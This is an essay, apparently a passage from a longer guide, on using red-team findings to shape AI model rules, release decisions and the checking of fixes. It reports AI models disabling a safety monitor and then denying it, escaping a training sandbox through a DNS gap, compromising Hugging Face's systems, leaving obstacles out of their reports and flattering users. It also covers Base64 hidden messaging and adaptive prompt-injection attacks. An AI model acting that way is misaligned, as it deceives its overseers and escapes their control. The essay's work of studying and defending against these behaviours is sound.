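On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. The model should serve what people actually intend, minimize harm, be honest and open about its work, help people decide for themselves, and take care over those it affects. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists new guidance on using context, supporting people's choices and following social norms, while most of the detailed style guidance is gone.

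Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. The absolute limits, which OpenAI calls red lines, are the same, and so is the basic order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI also added some specific rules, including one that requires a model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. That rule would have applied when OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

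A broad value has one large advantage over a specific rule, because it can cover cases nobody wrote down. A rule against translating scam emails does not cover summarizing them, reading them aloud or turning them into subtitles. A model that understood why the rule existed would refuse to do any of these, but would still translate a scam email for a police officer who needed to read it.

But a value is much harder to check than a rule. A tester can find out in an afternoon whether a model translates scam emails, but "minimize harm" does not determine which requests to try or how to score the answers. Two graders could disagree about the police officer and both cite the same value. Some decisions also do not follow from any value. For example, a model could not derive OpenAI's list of approved voices by reasoning about honesty and care.

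Worked examples can show how a value applies to a specific case. The Spec has long included short prompts with a good answer and a bad one, and OpenAI tries to choose hard cases near the boundary. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its added examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about difficult cases. Red-team findings could supply harder examples, because a successful attack often shows exactly where the model or the staff misjudged the boundary. The scam translation would make a good example if OpenAI paired it with a request to translate a genuine bank letter.

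Reorganizing a long document can also remove old lessons by accident. The previous Spec had sections on loving humanity and being curious. OpenAI treated them as style guidance, but Mowshowitz argues they were substance. A sentence added after a serious finding could easily look like clutter to an editor who has never heard of the finding.

### Doctrine and what soldiers actually do

Armies put their lasting lessons into doctrine, the official written guidance on how their forces fight and train. In the US Army, short publications set out principles, field manuals add detail, and training circulars explain how to do particular tasks. The Army's newer guide to after-action reviews is a training circular that supplements the field manual and the principles on training. The Army can therefore improve its instructions for running a review without changing the principles, much as OpenAI could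 add an example to the Spec without changing its five values.

Soldiers may still not do what the documents prescribe. In December 2025 the University of Greenwich summarized research by John Tull, Tom Dyson and others, based on 71 interviews and comparisons between Estonia, the Netherlands and Ukraine. They concluded that the main problem was getting lessons into everyday practice, rather than the formal process for collecting them. Soldiers learned mostly from one another, which the researchers considered fragile, and official systems were not very visible or trusted. They recommend structured handovers and feedback between informal and formal learning. They also want learning to count in people's careers, and the Portuguese Army is already implementing this advice.

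Interviews are good for finding out why people ignore a database, but they cannot establish how much worse the same units would have done without written procedures. The research therefore supports taking other measures in addition to writing rules, rather than writing fewer rules.

An AI developer has to change its staff's habits as well as its model. People who label thousands of training examples may keep applying the old version of a fraud rule from memory after the company amends it. The person who wrote the new version could label the first 50 examples with them to find out which ones the wording does not settle.

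A developer can directly measure how closely its model follows the written rules. OpenAI has published a set of tests, Model Spec Evals, that covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, a little of which comes from judging old models by rules written after their release. But a few examples per rule cannot establish that a model has learned a particular lesson.

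OpenAI says that its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the text and cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted that OpenAI had reported a striking example only a week before it published the new version: an agent took out a safety monitor, then denied it.

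### The case for writing rules anyway

Models may need more than a short list of goals, even if they break written rules and are getting better at judgment. OpenAI accepts that intelligence can replace detailed rules in a subject like mathematics, where answers are right or wrong, but argues that it cannot settle which tradeoff to make when people disagree about values. A model also works only from the conversation, which rarely shows who the user is, what they will do with the answer or which other safeguards are in place.

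Written rules help the people involved at least as much as the model. Without a written rule, a red teamer who reports that a model translates scam emails cannot tell whether the company overlooked the problem or decided to allow it. OpenAI's staff have found that they can often reach agreement once they write a tradeoff down precisely enough to see what they disagree about. Outsiders can also criticize a published rule more easily than a preference implicit in training data.

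Staff can satisfy a rule's wording with keyword lists and minimum compliance while missing its purpose. Rules also go out of date. The Spec once included advice to show work on difficult calculations, but OpenAI's newer models learn to do this in training. Each rule should carry a reference to the finding behind it, so that editors can tell an obsolete rule from one that still prevents harm. An editor who wants to delete the line about translations could then look up the Portuguese email and try it on the current model first.

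## Using findings to decide on release

Some findings are still unresolved when the launch date arrives. Suppose the company has retrained the agent that leaked passwords, but red teamers can still trick it on 4 percent of forms. The company could delay the launch to train the agent further, release it without access to saved passwords, offer it only to a few hundred testers, or launch on schedule and accept the risk. Engineers can estimate how many passwords each option would expose, but someone with authority over the launch has to decide what number is acceptable.

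### The steps before a release

The largest developers have published safety frameworks for these decisions, mainly covering the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The developer tests what the model can do and compares the result with a threshold it wrote down beforehand. A model that reaches the threshold needs certain protections. The developer tests those too and estimates the risk that remains with them in place, called the residual risk. Then a senior person approves or refuses the release.

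A red-team finding can affect this sequence at two points. An attack on an unprotected model may reveal a dangerous ability that the standard tests missed, which pushes the model over a threshold. An attack on the finished product may get past a protection, which raises the residual risk even though the model is no more capable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently minimize the risk from a model that reaches "High" before deploying it. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In hacking, a model reaches "Critical" if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

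OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in the summer of 2026. On August 7, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities and was pausing some of its work. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident. By then OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

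OpenAI still released Astra that month, with stronger safeguards and limited access. So OpenAI can release a model rated Critical, but it has to demonstrate more protection first.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches one. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches a level needs a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before general release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has long paired more dangerous abilities with stricter protections. Version 3, from February 2026, puts more weight on regular reports in which Anthropic presents the evidence on the risks from its models as a whole.

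### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot block a launch that the leadership wants. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

The board committee can halt a release, as Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for nonprofit control of OpenAI, points out. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had formally requested a delay twice and had often asked for more information. Many companies have a committee with strong powers on paper, so it matters that this one has used its powers.

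Outsiders often cannot tell who makes the final decision on release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. A framework that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54 percent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

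The scores reflect what companies had written by late 2025, so a company would score well for an excellent document it ignored, and badly for a vague one even if its practices were strict.

The law has begun to give these documents some force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it meets Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI explains that its older Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond what the law requires and may define catastrophic risk differently. A release could therefore violate the Preparedness Framework without violating the one OpenAI wrote for regulators.

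### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's best-documented release mistake involved a risk that its framework did not cover. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company rolled out an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

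OpenAI's first explanation, on April 29, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the decision in much more detail. ("Sycophancy" is the usual word in AI research for telling users what they want to hear.)

The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent information. Each had looked good when staff tested it separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

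The company then ran its usual checks before launch:

| Check | What it found |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behavior | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that could block a launch | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behavior "felt" slightly off |

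None of the expert testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the Model Spec already discouraged it, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. The company also reserved red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, so it may not have red-teamed a routine update.

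OpenAI launched because the numbers were encouraging, despite a vague warning from experienced people. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that had learned to flatter people would therefore have done well in the trial. The expert testers were one of the few checks that did not depend on whether users were pleased.

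Still, the testers lost the argument for understandable reasons. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before a release. Odd models are common during development, and testers can struggle to say what is wrong with one. But Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the testers who had tried the model.

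OpenAI was much quicker to correct the mistake. It monitored the new version for two days, and by Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account of the causes may be incomplete. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's second account mentions the system prompt only as part of the fix.

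### What OpenAI promised, and whether it held

Restoring the old model corrected the error. OpenAI also promised to change how it approves launches:

- Faults of behavior, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can block a launch, even if staff cannot measure them precisely and user trials look good.
- Hands-on testing carries more weight in the final decision.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the launch process.
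- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Even small updates come with an explanation of their known limitations.

OpenAI did keep the sycophancy tests for its next major release, GPT-5. In the system card published in August 2025, the new main model's sycophancy score was a little over a third of GPT-4o's, where lower is better.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI now acts on strange behavior before launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on one task for a long time. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring that follows a whole run. It should have done something similar with GPT-4o, treating what people noticed in use as a reason to stop and improve the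 tests.

In a less clear case from November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol knowing that they tended to leave obstacles out of their reports, and relied on the extra Codex instructions to limit this. That may have been reasonable, since the models also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But it means that a developer can still release a model with a known behavioral fault that counts as a "blocking concern".

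None of these cases repeats the dilemma of April 2025, when the measurements were good and only the testers were uneasy. Outsiders cannot know whether OpenAI kept its most important promise until it describes a launch that it stopped because of testers' concerns alone.

### The pause of September 2026

A review just before launch comes too late for some failures. The main model in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, for example, was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

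日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how another research model escaped its training environment on September 20. The environment should have had no internet connection, but the agent, which was training on search tasks, found a gap in its DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking into it three minutes later. It then took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch had failed.

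OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The public versions of ChatGPT kept running. During the pause, OpenAI investigated the gap and blocked it at two independent layers. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the company also decided not to restart the affected training run, although its reward system already penalized such escapes. It planned to begin a new run with more measures to keep the model on task.

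Anthropic had similar trouble that summer. 北京商报 reported that, after reviewing more than 141,000 hacking-test runs, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems because an outside partner had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused nonessential training.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out how the company handles a model from training to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review at each stage before they move to the next.

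| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions |
| Staff use | The internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring | Further safety tests, automated attacks, and alerts from staff use; outside tests for the most capable models |
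| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse | None, but monitoring continues |

Moving a model from research to staff use is a big step, because a misbehaving agent can then alter the systems OpenAI uses to build its models. Before that step, OpenAI replays records of real coding work to see how the new model would have acted. It also installs the same filters against biological and hacking misuse that the public version will have.

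OpenAI now has teams of its own models try to escape from the research environment. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop. That would have been far faster than two and a half hours, but it would not have shortened the 18 minutes before a person looked at the alert.

The new checks require time and money. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. OpenAI also held back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed longer to meet its safety standards, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Some critics were not reassured. On the day OpenAI published the new procedure, EconoTimes also reported that California had sued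 the company over at least 80 escapes from testing environments, seeking a court order for safeguards.

**Safety cases.** OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability makes a model's behavior harder to predict.

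Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument that a developer can use in an AI safety case. The developer can argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. For the password agent, the company might argue that the filter stops passwords from reaching unfamiliar sites, however the agent behaves. The company would have to list its evidence and the conditions the argument depends on, such as the filter running in every version of the product.

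Red teamers can then attack each condition. If a red teamer finds a version without the filter, the argument fails for that version, even if the agent's average test score is excellent. The September escape similarly disproved the claim that OpenAI's training environment had no route to the internet. A company with a written safety case can look up which other decisions relied on such a claim, while a company with only a list of test scores may not notice that any did.

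### Results with and without protections

A safety test can measure a model with or without its protections. Testing without them shows how much harm the model could do if someone got around them, and testing with them shows how difficult they are to get around.

Suppose two models each help with 1 percent of dangerous requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can do without protections | 50% | 4% |
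| Requests that get past the protections | 2% | 25% |
| Requests that succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Requests that succeed if a new jailbreak gets past 80% of the time | 40% | 3.2% |

The models look equally safe in the third row, but a new jailbreak would make A much more dangerous than B. A developer that knew only the combined figure would have no reason to treat them differently. (The multiplication assumes that a jailbroken model is as capable as an unprotected one, which may overstate the danger if the jailbreak works by disguising the request.)

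Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried this approach on four models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough to get past the safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

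| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 scored about the same on chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with harmful requests far more often. Claude and Gemini refused about as often as o1 and scored lower on knowledge, so a failure of their protections would have mattered less. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60 percent for knowledge and 20 percent for compliance, and only GPT-4o exceeded both. Because those limits were only illustrative, and a model can answer chemistry exam questions without being much help in a laboratory, the results do not establish that any of the four was safe or unsafe to release.

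Companies' own reports on models of that period varied in what they covered. OpenAI published results for o1 both with its protections and in a version that rarely refused. Anthropic tested versions of Claude that rarely refused, but did not report how well the protected versions held up. Google reported how well the protected version of Gemini 1.5 held up, but did not report tests of one that rarely refused. Meta wrote only that it had not detected a meaningful increase in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1. Bowen and colleagues found no safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1. The distinction between protected and unprotected versions matters even more for models like Llama and R1, because anyone who downloads one can try to remove its protections.

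Even a report with both results can omit the facts a reader most needs to judge the decision to release: which serious findings were still open at launch, who accepted the risk, and whether anybody objected. A developer could publish the number of open findings at each severity level, and the job title of the person who accepted the risk, without revealing how any attack works.

### Fixed thresholds and human judgment

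A threshold is most useful when a launch is close and people want it to go ahead. If a company wrote down in January that a model with a certain ability needs a certain protection, a manager who wants to launch without it in June has to break a rule rather than just win an argument, perhaps against a red team that started late and is still writing up its findings. With Astra, OpenAI had defined Critical before it had a model that might meet the definition, and the result led to delays and stronger safeguards.

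A threshold works only for a danger that somebody foresaw. No ability test would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o, because flattery did not require a new ability. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Open-ended red teaming is the obvious way to look for them, but a framework built around a few named dangers may have no category for what the red team finds.

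Many thresholds also depend on judgment more than they appear to. Every company scored under 25 percent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and their frameworks often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. For example, OpenAI's framework requires it to have "sufficiently minimized" a risk, but two executives could look at the same jailbreak results and disagree about whether it had.

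Testers' judgment is also fallible, and those who feel uneasy about a model are often wrong. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty updates and 20 percent of the sound ones. In 1,000 updates, they would warn about 40 faulty ones and 190 sound ones, so only about 17 percent of their warnings would be correct.

That is still more than three times the usual rate of faults. If a short investigation would find the fault, it is worth delaying a launch whenever

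0.17 × *H* > *D*

where *H* is the harm from releasing a faulty update and *D* is the cost of the delay. The company should investigate if a bad release would be about six times as costly as the delay. For a product that hundreds of millions of people use, a few days' delay would usually pass that test. In April 2025, OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for their worst examples and written a quick test for whatever those had in common.

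A company should hold a release if the model misses a test threshold or if staff raise a serious warning based on their own judgment, even when the other evidence is good. This will delay some harmless updates. The company can limit the delays by giving each warning a deadline and a named person who must either find the fault or sign a statement explaining why the launch can proceed.

### When companies change the rules

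A company can also get past a threshold by rewriting it. Stelling and colleagues found that several revisions weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported that another outside review found leading companies quietly backing away from some of their safety protocols.

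The companies' main reason for loosening their commitments is competition. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause training if it could not put the required protections in place. In version 3, Anthropic no longer promises to do this regardless of what its rivals do. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk of severe harm would not meaningfully increase.

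This argument has some merit, because a long pause by one company could achieve little if its customers and researchers moved to a competitor. However, several companies now measure their risk partly against one another, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across the industry. Each company could truthfully claim to be no riskier than its competitors even as risk rose at all of them.

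OpenAI's conduct in 2026 also weakens the claim that one company cannot stop without falling behind. It paused twice, acknowledged the downsides, and remained one of the leading developers. But those pauses lasted about two weeks, and a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's proposal that all developers stop at agreed thresholds until they can show that their safeguards are adequate. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold for this check or what a developer would have to do to pass, and these are the details that rivals are most likely to dispute.

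Some framework changes are improvements. When OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, it had just learned that isolation alone could not contain its models, and a framework that ignored this would have been worse. But Astra was also approaching the highest threshold in the existing version. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is learning from its findings or loosening its rules to release its next product. Competition does not justify omitting that record, because publishing it takes almost no work. The record should show the old wording beside the new, name the findings behind the change, and state whether any model awaiting release would have failed under the old version.

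## Checking that a fix works

Closing a finding means deciding that it needs no further work. Nobody watches a closed finding, so closing one by mistake can do more harm than leaving it overdue. The engineer who wanted to close the password finding after adding a filter had little evidence that the filter worked, because nobody had tried a different attack.

### What closure should require

Before closing a finding as fixed, a developer should be able to show four things:

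| Requirement | How to check it for the password agent |
|---|---|
| The original failure no longer happens | Repeat the red team's attack on the retrained agent, with the password filter off |
| Varied versions of the attack fail too | Change the website, the form, the wording and the goal, for instance to redirecting a parcel |
| Nothing else broke | Confirm that the agent still completes ordinary forms and passes its older tests |
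| Someone other than the fixer checked | Have red teamers who did not work on the repair choose the variations and score the results |

The company made two repairs, the training and the filter, and a test with both in place cannot show whether the training worked. The team therefore has to run the first check with the filter off. It should then repeat the attack on the complete product, since that is what customers will use.

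The variations are most informative if the training staff have never seen them. The red team could write 50 before the repair begins, share 25 for training and keep the rest for the final check. CSET also suggests measuring the "edit distance" between prompts, meaning how many characters or words differ. If testers could break the old model by changing three words of a refused prompt and need to change 40 to break the new one, the repair has made their work harder. The measure is crude because swapping one word for a synonym can affect the model's response more than rewriting a paragraph.

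Side effects are easy to miss in a small test. Suppose the old agent completed 95 percent of ordinary forms and the new one completes 93 percent. The developer would have to try about 2,200 forms with each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that drop.

US airports provide good evidence that fixes need an independent checker. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers, sends undercover testers through its checkpoints with fake weapons and bombs. *TSA Covert Testing*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results of tests in which airport staff and teams from headquarters ran the same scenarios. In three successive six-month periods, from late 2016 to early 2018, checkpoint screeners caught a larger share of the items when airport staff ran the tests than when headquarters teams did. The gap exceeded TSA's own limit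 for reliable results each time, though the two groups' results for checked baggage agreed well.

This gap can arise without cheating. At one airport, the official in charge of testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often recognized a test because the same bag always held the fake weapon. A training team makes the same mistake when it checks a fix with the attack wording it trained on.

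### Turning red-team examples into regression tests

A regression test is one that developers repeat after every change to check that an old fault has not returned. Red-team findings are a natural source of such tests. Ahmad and colleagues explain that human red teaming takes a lot of time and money, so OpenAI tries to turn the results into tests it can repeat quickly and cheaply.

OpenAI's work on DALL-E 3, its 2023 image generator, is an early example. Red teamers with open-ended instructions found gaps in the model's protections against misleading, self-harm and sexually explicit images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4, its main language model at the time, write more prompts like the ones the testers had used.

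In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used GPT-4 as a classifier to check whether this language model had refused each forbidden request or rewritten it enough to comply with the rules.

The classifier judged the text of the request, so it could have missed a harmless-sounding description that still produced a forbidden picture. Testers had used such descriptions, called "visual synonyms", against DALL-E. GPT-4 wrote the extra prompts and also judged the results, so if it could not recognize a disguise, it might have neither used it in the prompts nor caught it in the results. Developers can reduce this risk by having people score a sample of the results and by adding prompts from testers who have not seen the generated ones.

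Some findings concern a model's abilities, so there is no forbidden answer for a classifier to look for, and developers need a different kind of test. For example, red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which could let it pass on messages that people would not notice. OpenAI responded with further evaluations in which the model encrypted or compressed a text and another model tried to recover it.

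Because a model's answers vary, the developer should run each prompt several times and compare the failure rate with the previous version's. The developer should also test similar harmless requests, so that a model cannot pass by refusing everything.

### How many clean attempts are enough

Suppose that a model fails on a share *p* of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 percent and solve for *p*:

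(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20, which is why 3/*n* is called a 95 percent upper bound.

| Attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 140,000 |
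| 150 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

(The approximation is slightly too high for small tests, so the first row uses the exact formula.)

A model that has resisted 300 attacks in a row could still fail 1 percent of the time, or 10,000 times in a million attempts. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

The team in the invented review predicted that the retrained agent would obey hidden instructions in fewer than 2 percent of form-filling tasks. To support that claim, the team needs 150 attempts with no failures. If the agent fails once, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, so the team needs about 240 attempts in total.

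Twenty failed attempts in a row show that something has changed, because the original attack worked 40 percent of the time and an unrepaired agent would almost never resist it 20 times in a row. But if the original attack had worked only 5 percent of the time, an unrepaired agent would resist 20 in a row about 36 percent of the time. Confirming a fix therefore takes more attempts for rare failures than for common ones, though a busy team will be tempted to make fewer.

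The number of attempts can also overstate how much evidence a test provides. If the team tries 30 wordings ten times each, it has 300 attempts, but the ten runs of one wording will probably turn out alike. In the worst case, the test provides only as much evidence as 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 percent. Scoring mistakes can raise the bound too. If the classifier misses half of all failures, 300 attempts that it scores as clean leave an upper bound of 2 percent instead of 1.

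The team should choose the number of attempts in advance and count every run of the test. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has only a 5 percent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure. If the team runs that test five times, making small adjustments in between that don't help, the chance of at least one run without a failure is about 22 percent.

### Attackers who adapt

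All of this assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent misreading an ordinary form, but an attacker looks for the attempts that work and repeats them.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past a fix. A test of 300 random wordings would show no failures 97 percent of the time. An attacker whose program tries 30,000 wordings has a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then use that wording on every agent within reach with a success rate close to 100 percent, even though the failure rate among random wordings is still one in 10,000.

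In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. Most of the defenses' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of attacks or a weak automated attacker. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

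One defense repeats the user's request after any untrusted text to keep the model on the user's task. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1 percent when they tested it on the fixed attacks in a public benchmark. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, and people in an online competition found another 178 successful attacks.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a real product, which would usually combine several defenses. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not what it would cost a criminal to break it.

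*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller but still large gap. Several defenses that did very well on fixed attacks let through up to 50 percent of adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the researchers used only 40 cases for each model. They chose these cases because they were vulnerable, so the rate across all cases would presumably be lower. They attribute the gap partly to training examples that covered too few attack strategies, and partly to defenses that judged each piece of incoming text separately, without checking whether the agent's actions still served the user's task.

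Before closing a finding, a developer needs evidence besides the failure rate. A red teamer who knows how the fix works should get a set amount of time and computing power to defeat it. If the attempt fails, the record should state the effort, for example "two testers and an automated attacker, 40 hours, no success". This is less precise than a percentage, but it shows the person closing the finding how hard the fix was tested.

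Developers should put more effort into testing fixes for more severe findings, because short tests make a system look more secure than it is. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* describes a test of a US weapon system that was cut short after the testers had 41 hours with it. Defense officials told GAO that a determined enemy could spend months or years on the same target, and the Pentagon's testing office found that longer tests generally uncover more weaknesses.

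### Whether the US military fixed what its red teams found

US government auditors have checked whether agencies fixed the weaknesses that red teams found. Much of the detail is secret, but the public parts show how often fixes stalled and why.

The Defense Department has cyber red teams, which break into its networks and weapons as an enemy might. In December 2012, the department's inspector general reported that the organizations the teams tested were not effectively correcting or tracking the weaknesses found. The department agreed with every recommendation. In March 2020, the inspector general's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* reported that organizations still did not consistently fix weaknesses or put the unfixed ones on a formal plan. Some of these weaknesses dated from the earlier audit.

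The auditors found causes in both the organizations and the department above them. The organizations had failed to work out how the weaknesses affected their missions, prioritize funding for repairs, or pass the red teams' reports to everyone who needed them. Nobody in the department was responsible for making sure that repairs happened, and the department had no process for holding the organizations to account.

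The public version omits the total numbers of repaired and unrepaired weaknesses, but it gives figures for US Southern Command. The command sent the auditors screenshots, policies and procedures as evidence that it had repaired 19 of 41 weaknesses.

Of the audit's 14 recommendations, DoD OIG closed one immediately and classed the other 13 as "resolved" but open. "Resolved" meant only that managers and auditors had agreed on what to do. A later DoD OIG list shows four still open, one about Southern Command's unrepaired weaknesses and three about the red teams' staffing, training and tools.

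GAO found something similar in weapons under development. Nearly all the major programs the military tested between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses that could defeat their missions. In one case, testers found that only one of the 20 weaknesses from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and they used the others to take control of the system again. Program officials said they had identified a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being put in place. Another test team exploited ten weaknesses already known from earlier assessments.

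GAO's broader explanation was that the department had paid little attention to the cybersecurity of weapons until about 2014. Many programs had no major requirement for it, so their managers saw no reason to have it tested. Repairs can also be slow for good reasons. One program was supposed to install software fixes within 21 days, but fully testing a fix could take months. Some weapons can receive updates only at particular bases.

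Many officials told GAO that their systems were secure, but officials at one agency could not cite any test results and instead listed the protections they had installed. Such a list would have included an alarm that correctly detected the attackers in one test, even though operators ignored it because it was always red.

### Nine weaknesses at the airports

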